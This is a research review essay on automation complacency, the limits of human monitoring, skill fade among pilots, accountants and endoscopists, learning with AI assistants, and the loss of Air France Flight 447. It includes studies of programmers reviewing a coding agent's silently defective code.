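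Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. For some people the automatic system caught 14 of them in every block, and for others it caught 9. For the rest it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next. Everyone did twelve blocks over four sessions, and the automatic system shut down completely for the last two.

The people whose machine kept changing soon caught more than 80% of the faults that it missed. Those whose machine was constant caught far fewer, and the difference grew with time. The constant group improved after the shutdown but did not catch up, although both groups had been equally good at the task when they practised it by hand.

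People were as complacent with a constant machine that caught only 9 faults in 16 as with one that caught 14. A machine that misses seven faults in 16 is very bad, so good performance does not explain their complacency. Wiener and Curry had guessed that moderately reliable equipment might be the most dangerous, but within this range complacency depended on whether the machine's reliability stayed constant, not on how high it was. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people form an opinion of a machine early and stop revising it if nothing changes.

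Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments of this kind with 40 people. Constant reliability again made people substantially worse at noticing failures, after about 20 minutes. But when watching the meters was their only task, they did it very well, whether or not the machine's reliability was constant. The poor results therefore came from dividing attention between tasks, not from an inability to watch a meter. This does not contradict Mackworth, because the sessions lasted 30 minutes and his watchers were at their best in the first half-hour.

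### Is it rational to stop looking?

An operator who checks a reliable machine less often may be using his time well. Suppose he spends five minutes of every hour checking a controller that fails once in 2,400 hours. He will do 200 hours of checking for each failure he finds. If his time costs $50 an hour, that is $10,000 per failure, which is too much to spend to save a $2,000 batch but well worth it to keep a reactor from bursting. We cannot call an operator complacent for checking less often until we know what a failure would cost.

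Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users before the main experiment in *Looks Fine to Me*. The users said they checked the AI's work less when little was at stake, when they were short of time, or when it had done well before. Similarly, in a 2025 survey of 319 office workers cited by Margondai and colleagues, those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking about its output. This correlation is based on self-reports, so it does not show whether their confidence was misplaced.

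The people in Parasuraman's experiment are harder to excuse on grounds of efficiency. They had some reason to neglect the meters, because the researchers had told them to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel. But the people with the changing machine had the same instructions, and they noticed many more faults and did no worse with the joystick and the fuel. Those with the constant machine could apparently have watched it better without doing worse at the other tasks.

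Experience is also a poor guide to rare failures. A machine that fails at random in 0.3% of cases still has a 5% chance of getting 1,000 cases in a row right. An operator who has seen 1,000 good results therefore can't rule out a failure rate of 3 in 1,000, which would be intolerable in a plant where one failure could kill people. He can reasonably relax if failures cause only small losses, but he would need a much longer record to relax about disasters.

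The operator's interests may also differ from his employer's. If the paperwork has a deadline and the controller almost never fails, an operator who does the paperwork will nearly always be glad he did. The company may be relying on him to catch the one failure in 2,400 hours while rewarding him only for work that takes his attention off the controller.

### Recovering after a failure

Even an operator who notices a failure immediately may be slow to deal with it. Endsley and Kiris tested this in 1995 with a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that reasons from rules, gave people different amounts of help. When the system failed, people who had known less about the situation took longer to decide what to do. How much people knew depended largely on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought that people with less control knew less probably because they had gone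 from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

They thought simple inattention was a less likely cause. This matters for the remedy because a passive operator may look at the right display all day and still not draw the conclusions he would have drawn if he were making the decisions himself.

A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments examined whether this gets worse as machines do more. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. A machine can gather information, analyse it, choose an action or carry one out. In medicine, for example, it might point out an abnormal symptom, suggest a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or run the pump that delivers the drug. The researchers counted a system as more automated if it did more at any of these stages or took on a later stage.

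Because the experiments measured very different things, the researchers compared only rankings, using a statistic called Kendall's tau. It takes every pair of conditions in an experiment and asks whether the more automated one did better or worse:

τ = (pairs where more automation did better − pairs where it did worse) / all pairs

If an experiment has three degrees of automation and performance falls at every step, τ is −1. If performance is worse in two of the three comparisons and better in the third, τ is −0.33. The calculation needs a small correction when there are ties.

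With more automation, people and machines together performed better while everything worked (average τ = 0.51 across 16 experiments). When the automation failed completely and people had to do the task by hand, more automation went with worse performance (average τ = −0.34 across 9 experiments). With more automation, people also tended to know less about what was going on (−0.29) and to find the work less demanding (−0.24), though both results varied a good deal between experiments. Endsley and Kiris's experiment was one of the clearer cases, with a τ of −0.84 for both awareness and performance after the failure.

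The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because the taller a tree is, the further it falls. Bainbridge's argument predicts this pattern, but here it appeared within a single experimental session, so it was not caused by years without practice. However, τ shows only the direction of a change, so an operator who takes a second longer would count the same as one who loses control completely.

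The most quoted result concerns the step from a machine that analyses information to one that also chooses what to do. In the experiments that included both kinds of machine, τ for performance after a breakdown was −0.90. Only two of those experiments measured manual performance after a breakdown, and both had authors in common with the meta-analysis. This is limited evidence for a design rule, but designers could let the machine diagnose and leave the choice of action to a person. The idea makes sense, since choosing an action forces a person to think about the situation.

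Most of the 18 experiments used students. Three used experts in realistic simulations, and the researchers found no sign that this changed the pattern, though with so few experiments they could easily have missed a difference. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can use such results to predict how people will perform in complex systems, because they think these differ in kind from simple ones. They would rather start with observations of complex work and draw principles from those.

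Their caution seems justified by research on a more familiar job, driving. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings on partly automated cars as mixed. Some researchers found that drivers looked away from the road much more with the automation on, but others found that driving with automation was about as demanding as ordinary driving.

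### Supervising an AI agent

Much recent monitoring consists of judging finished work rather than watching a dial. This avoids the decline in attention during a long watch but does little to prevent automation bias. In the 2023 mammography experiment, wrong suggestions misled radiologists even though they could see the image and were trained to read it.

Dissanayake and colleagues looked for similar failures among people supervising a coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes a program by itself. They analysed the work of 36 Python programmers (6 beginners, 23 intermediate and 7 advanced). Each did six short tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one that visibly failed an automatic check, and one with a silent defect, which passed the check but did not meet the written requirements. The researchers had warned everyone that the check covered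 only basic functions.

In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the balance was not zero. Running the task's example might not have revealed the error.

People fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so an employer would have learned almost nothing by asking whether they were sure.

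Laziness does not explain most of the 43 failures, since people relied on the automatic check alone in only 6 of them. In 23 they did something more, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work, but nothing aimed at a particular requirement. In 5 they tested for a plausible problem that was not the real one. In another 5 their own test exposed the defect but they did not realise it, and in 4 they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. Bainbridge described a similar problem in operators who wrote down numbers without noticing them.

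Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience of using AI agents made no measurable difference to how many they fixed, which suggests that people learn to find errors by programming rather than by supervising an AI agent. The 57% is a rough figure because there were only seven advanced programmers, but if it is close to right, a company that assigned its best programmers to this work would still miss a large share of such defects.

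Between the rounds, people saw how their first three programs had actually performed. They then fixed 51% of the silent defects, compared with 28% in the first round. They did not check more often, but they recognised more of the defects, and their confidence hardly changed. Practice may explain some of the improvement.

A visible failure may also have made people more careful, but only briefly. When a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, people fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a correct program came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. One success may have been enough to restore people's trust, but the second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. Across all tasks, people did no better on silent defects after a visible failure (40%) than before one (39%).

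The experiment has no group that reviewed a colleague's code or wrote its own, so we cannot tell how many of these defects people would have missed anyway. Some were hard to find. People fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task but only 8% in another. One participant said the tasks felt low stakes and that he or she would have checked more in serious work. On the other hand, this agent was wrong at first in two tasks out of three, and people working with a better one would have less reason to be suspicious.

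In 2026 research cited by Dissanayake and colleagues, Samuel Kaufman and others found that programmers were poor and overconfident judges of AI-written assertions, which are statements about what a program should do. The AI's stated confidence may not help them judge. Margondai and colleagues cite 2024 research which found that language models, when asked to rate their confidence, mostly gave figures between 80% and 100% whether or not their answers were right.

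### How much a monitor can catch

Bainbridge's phrase "humanly impossible" is too strong. Mackworth's watchers recovered after half an hour's rest, and people in Parasuraman's experiments detected failures very well when monitoring was their only task. Even with two other tasks, they caught more than 80% of failures when the machine's reliability kept changing. Advanced programmers succeeded in more than half of their attempts at silent defects, which an automatic check had missed.

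But these successes happened under conditions that don't exist with a reliable machine. In Parasuraman's experiment, a fault that only a person could correct occurred at least twice every ten minutes. An operator whose controller fails once a year gets no such reminders. No laboratory experiment can run long enough to measure how well that operator would do, so any figure is an extrapolation. Findings on rare signals and steady machines suggest the operator would do worse than the people in the laboratory.

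A passive monitor is therefore a poor main safeguard, even if he is skilled and conscientious. Suppose a company has a controller that fails once a year and assumes that its operator will notice 99 failures in 100. It will expect him to miss one failure a century. If he actually notices 60 in 100, he will miss one every two and a half years on average, and the company may have left out an automatic shutdown because it thought it already had a safeguard.

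## Whether skills fade when machines do the work

An operator who notices a failure in time still has to know what to do about it. Bainbridge thought operators lose this ability when a machine does their work. Researchers have since looked for such losses in pilots, doctors, programmers, students and accountants.

A good test measures what people can do without the machine. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that records of how people use AI show what they produced with it, but not whether they have become more able to work alone. Researchers also need to test people before they start using the machine, because someone who does badly afterwards may never have been good. And they need a comparison group that carries on without the machine, because scores can change for other reasons. The effect of the machine is then:

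effect = (change in unaided score of people who used the machine) − (change in unaided score of people who did not)

Suppose the scores of doctors who use AI for a year fall from 80 to 74 on an unaided test, while those of colleagues without AI fall from 80 to 77 because the second test is harder. The AI can account for only 3 of the 6 points. Even those 3 points may have another cause unless the hospital assigned the AI at random. If it gave the AI to its busiest doctors, fatigue may have lowered their scores.

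Few studies of experienced workers meet all of these conditions.

### Pilots and accountants

Airline pilots learn to fly by hand and then spend much of their careers supervising an autopilot. In 2010 Ebbatson and colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that their manual handling was related to how much they had flown recently. In 2016 Haslbeck and Hoermann asked 126 airline pilots to fly a precision approach, the guided descent to a runway, by hand. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, report that recent practice was a better predictor of performance in that study than total flying experience or time since flight school. A captain with decades of experience might therefore fly a worse approach than a junior colleague who had flown more that month.

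We would expect this pattern if skills fade, but neither result proves that they do. Haslbeck and Hoermann picked their pilots at random, which makes the sample representative, but they did not randomly assign how much each pilot practised. Pilots who are good at flying by hand may enjoy it and switch off the autopilot more often. In that case, their skill would explain why they practise more.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues instead varied how much automation 16 airline pilots had while flying routine and non-routine scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots had to follow the computer's steering instructions by hand when the autopilot was off. When the instructions were off too, they had to work out from their instruments where to steer. When all the automation was off, they also had to keep track in their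 heads of where they were and where they should be going.

The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well. Werfelman reports in *Use It or Lose It* (2015) that they had more trouble with the thinking that flying by hand requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the aircraft's position is "flat-out intellectual work".

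This is consistent with Haslbeck and Hoermann, because a pilot who is out of practice may fly an approach less precisely than a colleague but still adequately. But Casner and colleagues tested their pilots at only one stage of their careers, so we cannot tell how much skill each had lost. Navigating without a map may be harder than holding an altitude, and these pilots might have made more mistakes at it even when they qualified.

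Earlier research makes it more likely that the loss is real. In 1998 Arthur and colleagues combined the results of many studies of people who had stopped using a skill. According to Gan and Gan, Arthur's team found that unused skills decay, and that cognitive and accuracy-based skills decay faster than physical ones. Casner's results show the same order, but pilots may lose skills at a different rate because they never stop flying altogether.

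Bainbridge expected operators to lose both kinds of skill, but her description of a bad takeover emphasised gain and timing, meaning how far to turn a control and when. Casner's pilots seem to have kept this part of their skill fairly well. The timing of chemical plant operators might fade faster. An aircraft responds quickly to its controls, so a pilot can watch what happens and correct himself. An operator whose thermometer lags by a minute has to remember his last correction and predict its effect, which is closer to the mental work that Casner's pilots found hard.

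Office workers can lose cognitive skills too. In 2018 Tapani Rinta-Kahila published a study of accountants who had used an automated accounting system, one without AI, for more than a decade. When they had to work without it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, as Lenharo reports in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026). Without a comparison group, we cannot tell how much similar accountants who never had the system would have forgotten, but people seldom forget routine tasks they still do every month.

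### Colonoscopy without the AI

Researchers can use doctors' records to compare their work before and after a machine arrives. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems analyse the picture as the camera moves and mark suspicious spots on the screen. Hospitals judge endoscopists partly by their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

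Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the fall was probably not just due to chance.

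The study tested the same doctors without AI before and after it was introduced, but it had no comparison centres without AI during the same months, when other things also changed. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI.

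Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who suggests that the endoscopists may have found fewer adenomas because they were rushed or tired. This is possible, but their total workload may have risen much less than the number of colonoscopies in the study, because the study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, and the extra ones partly replaced screening work.

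A change in the patients is harder to rule out, though their ages cannot explain much. Over the whole study, the endoscopists found adenomas in about 36% of patients aged 60 or over and 15% of younger ones. For age alone to reduce the detection rate by 6 points, the share of older patients would have had to drop by about 29 percentage points, but the median age fell only from 62 to 59. The share of men rose, which should have raised the rate slightly, because men have more adenomas. The detection rate still fell after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. But they did not know why more than a third of the patients had a colonoscopy, and patients from the waiting list may have differed in ways that nobody recorded.

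The results with AI also suggest that something other than unaided skill may have changed. After AI was introduced, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of the colonoscopies that used it, compared with 28.4% of colonoscopies before. This difference could be due to chance, but randomised trials had found that AI raises detection by about 8 percentage points on average, so we might expect a rate of about 36%. If the new patients had fewer adenomas, the rate would have fallen both with and without AI.

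Budzyń and colleagues offer another explanation. The endoscopists in those trials also worked with AI on other patients, so their unaided work may already have got worse, which would make the AI look more helpful than it was. Both explanations fit the Polish figures. Including a few centres without AI would have helped decide between them.

The fall was also uneven. The unaided rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female endoscopists, but only from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. The men's drop could easily be chance. A small group with an unusually high starting rate probably owes some of it to luck, and its rate will tend to fall even if nothing else changes. There is no obvious reason why AI should affect women more, so the overall result may depend heavily on a few people who had a very good first three months.

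Even if the AI did cause the fall, the endoscopists may have kept their skill but looked less carefully on days without the AI because they were used to having it point things out. Budzyń and colleagues suggest something similar, that endoscopists become less motivated and less focused. An earlier experiment found that endoscopists' eyes moved around the picture less when they had AI. Osmani doubts that anyone with 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months, and thinks the endoscopists may have changed their habits instead.

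Whether a doctor misses an adenoma through lower effort or lost skill, the harm to the patient is the same. But a hospital could deal with lower effort by reminding its endoscopists to search the whole picture, whereas they would need practice to regain lost skill. To try to find out which is responsible, researchers could tell endoscopists in advance that an expert would review their next ten recordings. If their detection rate recovered at once, they had not lost the skill.

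*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, treats the Polish result as an early signal and lists changes over time, in the mix of patients and between seasons as other possible explanations. In a reply to letters about their paper, Budzyń and two colleagues described the work as "hypothesis-generating" and called for rigorous trials.

### Norway and Japan

Yuichi Mori, who worked on the Polish study, also took part in a Norwegian one that followed endoscopists after they had given up AI completely. For *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) recorded 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 endoscopists at three clinics. Each endoscopist worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The measure was the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp at least 5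 mm across. (A polyp is any such growth, and adenomas are one type.)

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced endoscopists found more polyps while they had the AI. Afterwards, neither group was significantly better or worse than before they had it. Six of the 13 endoscopists got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same, which is roughly what chance would produce.

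This result conflicts less with the Polish one than it seems to. The margin of error for the experienced group includes both a fall from 28% to about 23% and a rise to about 31%, so a true loss of 3 points would be compatible with both studies. The Norwegian study also had no comparison group. The inexperienced endoscopists may have improved through ordinary experience between 2021 and 2025, which would hide any harm from the AI.

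Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. When researchers measured the Polish endoscopists' unaided work, the endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. If the loss is temporary, the Polish endoscopists had probably changed their habits, since a skill lost through lack of use would not return as soon as the AI was removed.

But a Japanese study that also measured unaided work while AI was still in use found no decline. Okumura and colleagues, in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), followed a hospital for three years while it had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. They compared 2,356 patients examined with AI and 2,356 similar patients examined without it. In the rooms without AI, endoscopists who started with high detection rates kept them up, and those who started with low rates showed no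 significant change.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to the journal about their results, points out that endoscopists found significantly more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers in the rooms without AI. The letter suggests that AI may distract endoscopists with trivial growths. Patients were not randomly assigned to rooms, however, so those examined without AI may have had more cancers to find. The detection rate counts a tiny adenoma the same as a dangerous one, so it can stay level while endoscopists get worse at finding dangerous ones. It could also fall without much harm. In Poland, the average number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

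The Polish study therefore gives some reason to worry about experienced endoscopists who switch between working with and without AI, but the other two studies do not confirm it. None of the three shows that endoscopists lost a skill they could not regain by paying closer attention.

### Learning a task with AI from the start

Never-skilling is easier to test than skill fade. Researchers can choose a task that no participant has done before, so everyone starts with about the same ability, and then randomly choose who gets the machine.

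For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 software engineers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with it. All had instructions and could search the web, and half also had an AI assistant that could write both programs in full. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

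People who had used AI scored 50% on average and the rest scored 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Shen and Tamkin did the research. The paper also reports the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. People with AI finished only slightly sooner, and that difference could be chance.

The gap was widest on questions about debugging, which means finding out why a program goes wrong. People without AI had typically run into three errors while they worked, and people with AI only one. The people without AI probably learned from fixing their own errors. People who supervise an AI agent need debugging skills to find the agent's mistakes, such as the silent defects in Dissanayake's experiment.

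Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted people by how they had used the AI.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
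| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it until they understood | 2 | 24 | 86% |

People who asked the AI to explain things scored about as well as people who had no AI, or better. The explanations may not be the reason, because people chose how to use the AI, and those who asked good questions may have been more curious or better at programming to begin with. The highest score comes from only two people.

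The session took about an hour, and the researchers had told everyone to work as fast as they could. Someone who used Trio at work for a year would have many more chances to learn it. On the other hand, the assistant was a chatbot that responded only when asked, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with coding agents, which leave them less to do.

A logic-puzzle experiment tested people without AI before and after a period in which they could ask it for help. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people who put more effort into solving puzzles by themselves improved more. Once the researchers accounted for this effort and for initial ability, how often people asked for help made no difference to their improvement. Someone who struggles with a puzzle for ten minutes before asking for a hint may therefore learn more than someone who asks just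 as often but right away.

Longer records suggest that the harm also depends on who the learner is. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Those whose practice looked more reliant on AI generally improved more slowly, except for users who had been on teams for the leading university and school programming competitions. Perhaps these competitors used AI to add to their practice rather than replace it. But the site does not enforce any ban on AI, so the researchers had to infer who used it from patterns in the records, and users' results may include its help.

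### Tutors, chatbots and customer service

The clearest evidence that the design of the tool makes a difference comes from a randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, which could give them the answers. Others used the same model, instructed to give hints. The rest had no AI.

According to Fan, the chatbot raised students' scores on the practice problems by 48%, and the guided tutor raised them by 127%. In a later exam without AI, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than students who had never had AI. If the average without AI was 60 marks, the chatbot group's would have been about 50. A teacher who looked only at the practice problems would have thought these students were doing very well.

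Students who had used the guided tutor did about as well in the exam as those who had not used AI. The tutor caused no measurable harm, but its very large benefit during practice did not carry over to the exam.

Other trials had mixed results. Fan describes one by Barcaui with 120 people, in which those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. In trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 people, using AI also harmed people's later unaided work, mainly among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints. But in a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, those with access to an AI assistant later scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on a supervised test without it than those who had no access. Most of the gain remained a week later. The people who gained had mostly used the assistant to explain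 concepts, while those who had used it to write text lost their gains when they no longer had it.

Studies have found fairly consistently that people tend to learn when they still do the thinking and the AI explains or gives hints, and to learn less when it gives them the answer. But Fan points out that researchers have randomised which tool people get, not how much thinking they do with it. The same tool can lead one student to check every step and another to copy.

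Novices have also learned from AI at work. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during conversations. Tsipursky (2026) summarises their results in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the newer and less skilled agents gained the most. When the assistant broke down, agents who had been using it kept some of the improvement, apparently because they had picked up some of the habits of better colleagues from its suggestions.

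Breakdowns make a useful test because the agents did not choose when to work without the assistant. The study covers only one company, though, and breakdowns give weaker evidence than a randomised trial would. Tsipursky suggests that the agents learned because they could change a suggested reply, see how the customer reacted and apply what they learned in the next conversation. A student who copies a solution gets no such feedback. This would also explain why a tool can help novices even though it gives them answers, but nobody has tested this explanation directly.

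We know less about novice doctors. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combines five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and finds that less experienced endoscopists detect more adenomas with AI. None of the trials tested whether using AI changed how well they worked without it. The seven inexperienced Norwegians did no worse after using AI than before. But trainees are supposed to improve, and with no comparison group that trained without AI, we cannot tell whether AI slowed their improvement.

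### Does it matter if a skill disappears?

Few people would object if some skills faded, such as accountants' speed at adding columns of figures by hand. In their letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". When AI reliably finds polyps, they argue, endoscopists can spend less time searching each frame and more time checking that the camera covers the whole bowel and deciding which growths matter. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong.

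Shen and Tamkin made a similar judgement when they designed their quiz. They left out questions on writing code, partly because low-level details such as function names matter less now that AI can supply them. They kept questions on reading code, debugging and understanding concepts, because people need these skills to supervise an AI. The 17-point gap is therefore in skills that are still useful.

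A loss of skill may also be worth accepting if the machine helps enough. Suppose AI raises an endoscopist's detection rate by 8.1 points when it is on, as the trials found on average, and lowers it by 6 points when it is off, as in Poland. Patients as a group would benefit if the AI was on for more than about 43% of colonoscopies. If the trials exaggerated the benefit because their endoscopists' unaided work had already fallen by those 6 points, the AI would really add only 2.1 points, and it would have to be on for more than 74%. (In the Polish centres themselves, detection was lower than before even with the AI on, so no amount of use would have been enough if AI was the cause.)

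This reasoning works for colonoscopy because a missed adenoma does about the same harm whether the AI was on or off. It does not work for a plant or an aircraft if the machine is most likely to fail when conditions are already dangerous, because an average over all operating hours would hide the few minutes when the lost skill matters most.

Gan and Gan use a numerical example to show how an organisation can end up in this position without anyone being careless. In their model, an organisation relies on people and an automatic checker to find errors, and pays for its staff to practise only as much as seems worthwhile. With a mediocre checker, it finds 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when the checker first breaks down. With an excellent one, it finds 99.3% while the checker works, but the staff then add so little that the organisation stops paying for practice, and they find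 only 21.5% when the checker breaks down. These figures come from assumptions, not measurements. In the model, the better checker still lowers expected costs overall, so an organisation that minimises its average costs may choose to let its staff become very poor at finding errors alone.

A skill can safely disappear if nobody will need it again. If a company can wait two days for a failed accounting system to be repaired, it may not matter that its accountants have forgotten how to do the work by hand. But it matters a great deal if the company has told its regulator that its accountants will take over at once. Skills also matter when people need them to notice that a machine has gone wrong, since an accountant who no longer knows how to calculate a figure may not realise that it is wrong.

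## Takeover in real emergencies

Pilots who take over from an autopilot may have less than a minute to respond correctly, while an accountant who has forgotten a routine can usually look it up. The crew of Air France Flight 447 did not respond correctly, and later arguments about automation and flying skill seem to keep returning to their case. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report on the crash in July 2012, after searchers had recovered the flight recorders from the Atlantic seabed.

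### Air France 447

The Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. It had a captain and two copilots so that they could take turns resting. About three and a half hours into the flight, the captain left the cockpit to rest as the aircraft approached a belt of tropical storms. The copilot in the right-hand seat was the pilot flying, which at that point meant supervising the autopilot. He was 32 and had 2,936 flying hours, less than half as many as his colleague, the pilot monitoring.

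Airliners measure their speed with Pitot probes, small tubes that face the oncoming air. At 2:10:05, at 35,000 feet, the autopilot switched off because the measured speeds disagreed. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes. An alarm sounded, and the pilot flying said, "I have the controls." The flight computers also switched to a mode called alternate law, in which they no longer stop a pilot from stalling the aircraft. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when its angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose.

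The aircraft had started to roll to the right. The pilot flying swung his sidestick from side to side, almost as far as it would go, and pulled it back, so the nose rose and the aircraft climbed. A stall warning sounded briefly, twice. After 11 seconds the pilot monitoring said they had "lost the speeds" and began reading out messages from the central screen. When he noticed the climb, he told his colleague several times to go down. The pilot flying lowered the nose a little, but not enough to stop the climb, and the aircraft kept losing speed. By then the speed on the left-hand display was correct again, after being wrong for 29 seconds.

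The stall warning came back 46 seconds after the autopilot had switched off, and this time sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The pilot flying applied full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall. Neither pilot mentioned the warning. The pilot monitoring took control, and the pilot flying took it back almost at once without saying so.

The captain returned about a minute and a half after the trouble began. The aircraft was now falling at 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still up, and the stall warning had just stopped because the computers reject angle-of-attack readings when the measured speed is below 60 knots. When the pilot flying later lowered the nose, correctly, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by raising the nose and the warning stopped, so anyone judging his actions by the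 alarm would have wrongly concluded that raising the nose helped.

The crew never identified the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot switched off, killing everyone on board.

### Why nobody recognised the stall

The BEA thought that surprise explained the first pull on the stick fairly well, but not why the pilot flying kept pulling. When its investigators simulated the first minute without his inputs, the aircraft slowly rolled but stayed close to its original altitude.

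Other pilots have been just as startled. In 2003 ice blocked the probes of an A330 belonging to the Brazilian airline TAM. Both pilots pulled the nose up, one of them as far as the stick would go, and set off the stall warning. But they responded by pushing the nose down hard, and their altitude varied by less than 600 feet. Surprise can make a pilot do the wrong thing for a few seconds, but his next action depends more on whether he believes the warning.

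Training had given the crew of Flight 447 little reason to believe the stall warning. The two copilots had practised stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions, at about 10,000 feet, when they knew the warning was coming. An aircraft in normal flight is much closer to a stall at cruising altitude, and neither copilot had trained in flying by hand there. They had rehearsed a loss of speed readings in a simulator some months earlier, but without the stream of messages they now faced.

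The design of the cockpit made the fault harder to diagnose. The computers had detected that the speeds disagreed, but they displayed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot. The system failed obviously, as Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to do, with a loud alarm, but the pilots still had to work out why. The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show a pilot where to steer, vanished and reappeared several times, and sometimes indicated that the nose should go up. Another alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning.

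The pilot flying may also have believed that the aircraft could not stall, because its computers prevent stalls in normal operation. He seems to have feared that it was flying too fast. He said he had the impression they "have speed", and he cut the thrust and tried to extend the speedbrakes.

Poor teamwork may also have contributed. The captain had not clearly said who was in charge, and the less experienced pilot was nominally his replacement. Neither pilot could easily see what the other was doing with his sidestick. The pilot monitoring noticed the climb and gave instructions that the BEA judged imprecise but good enough for the moment. He then went back to looking for the fault and calling the captain. Closer teamwork might well have stopped the climb in the first minute. Poor teamwork is a weaker explanation for the last three minutes, when three pilots were in the cockpit and none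 of them recognised the stall.

Training and design seem to me the more important causes, because they would have endangered other crews too. The BEA studied thirteen other cases in which A330s or A340s, flown by five airlines, lost reliable speed readings in cruise. Almost all the crews who heard a stall warning in earlier incidents thought it surprising and irrelevant. Those crews did not crash, so these shared conditions cannot fully explain why Flight 447 did, but they do explain why a crash of this kind was likely to happen to some crew.

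### Had the pilots lost a skill?

Later writers have often treated the crash as proof that autopilots weaken pilots' ability to fly by hand. The journalist William Langewiesche made a similar argument in Vanity Fair in 2014. He assumed four minutes of hand-flying for each take-off and landing, which would mean that the pilot flying had flown by hand for a little over two of his 368 hours in the previous six months.

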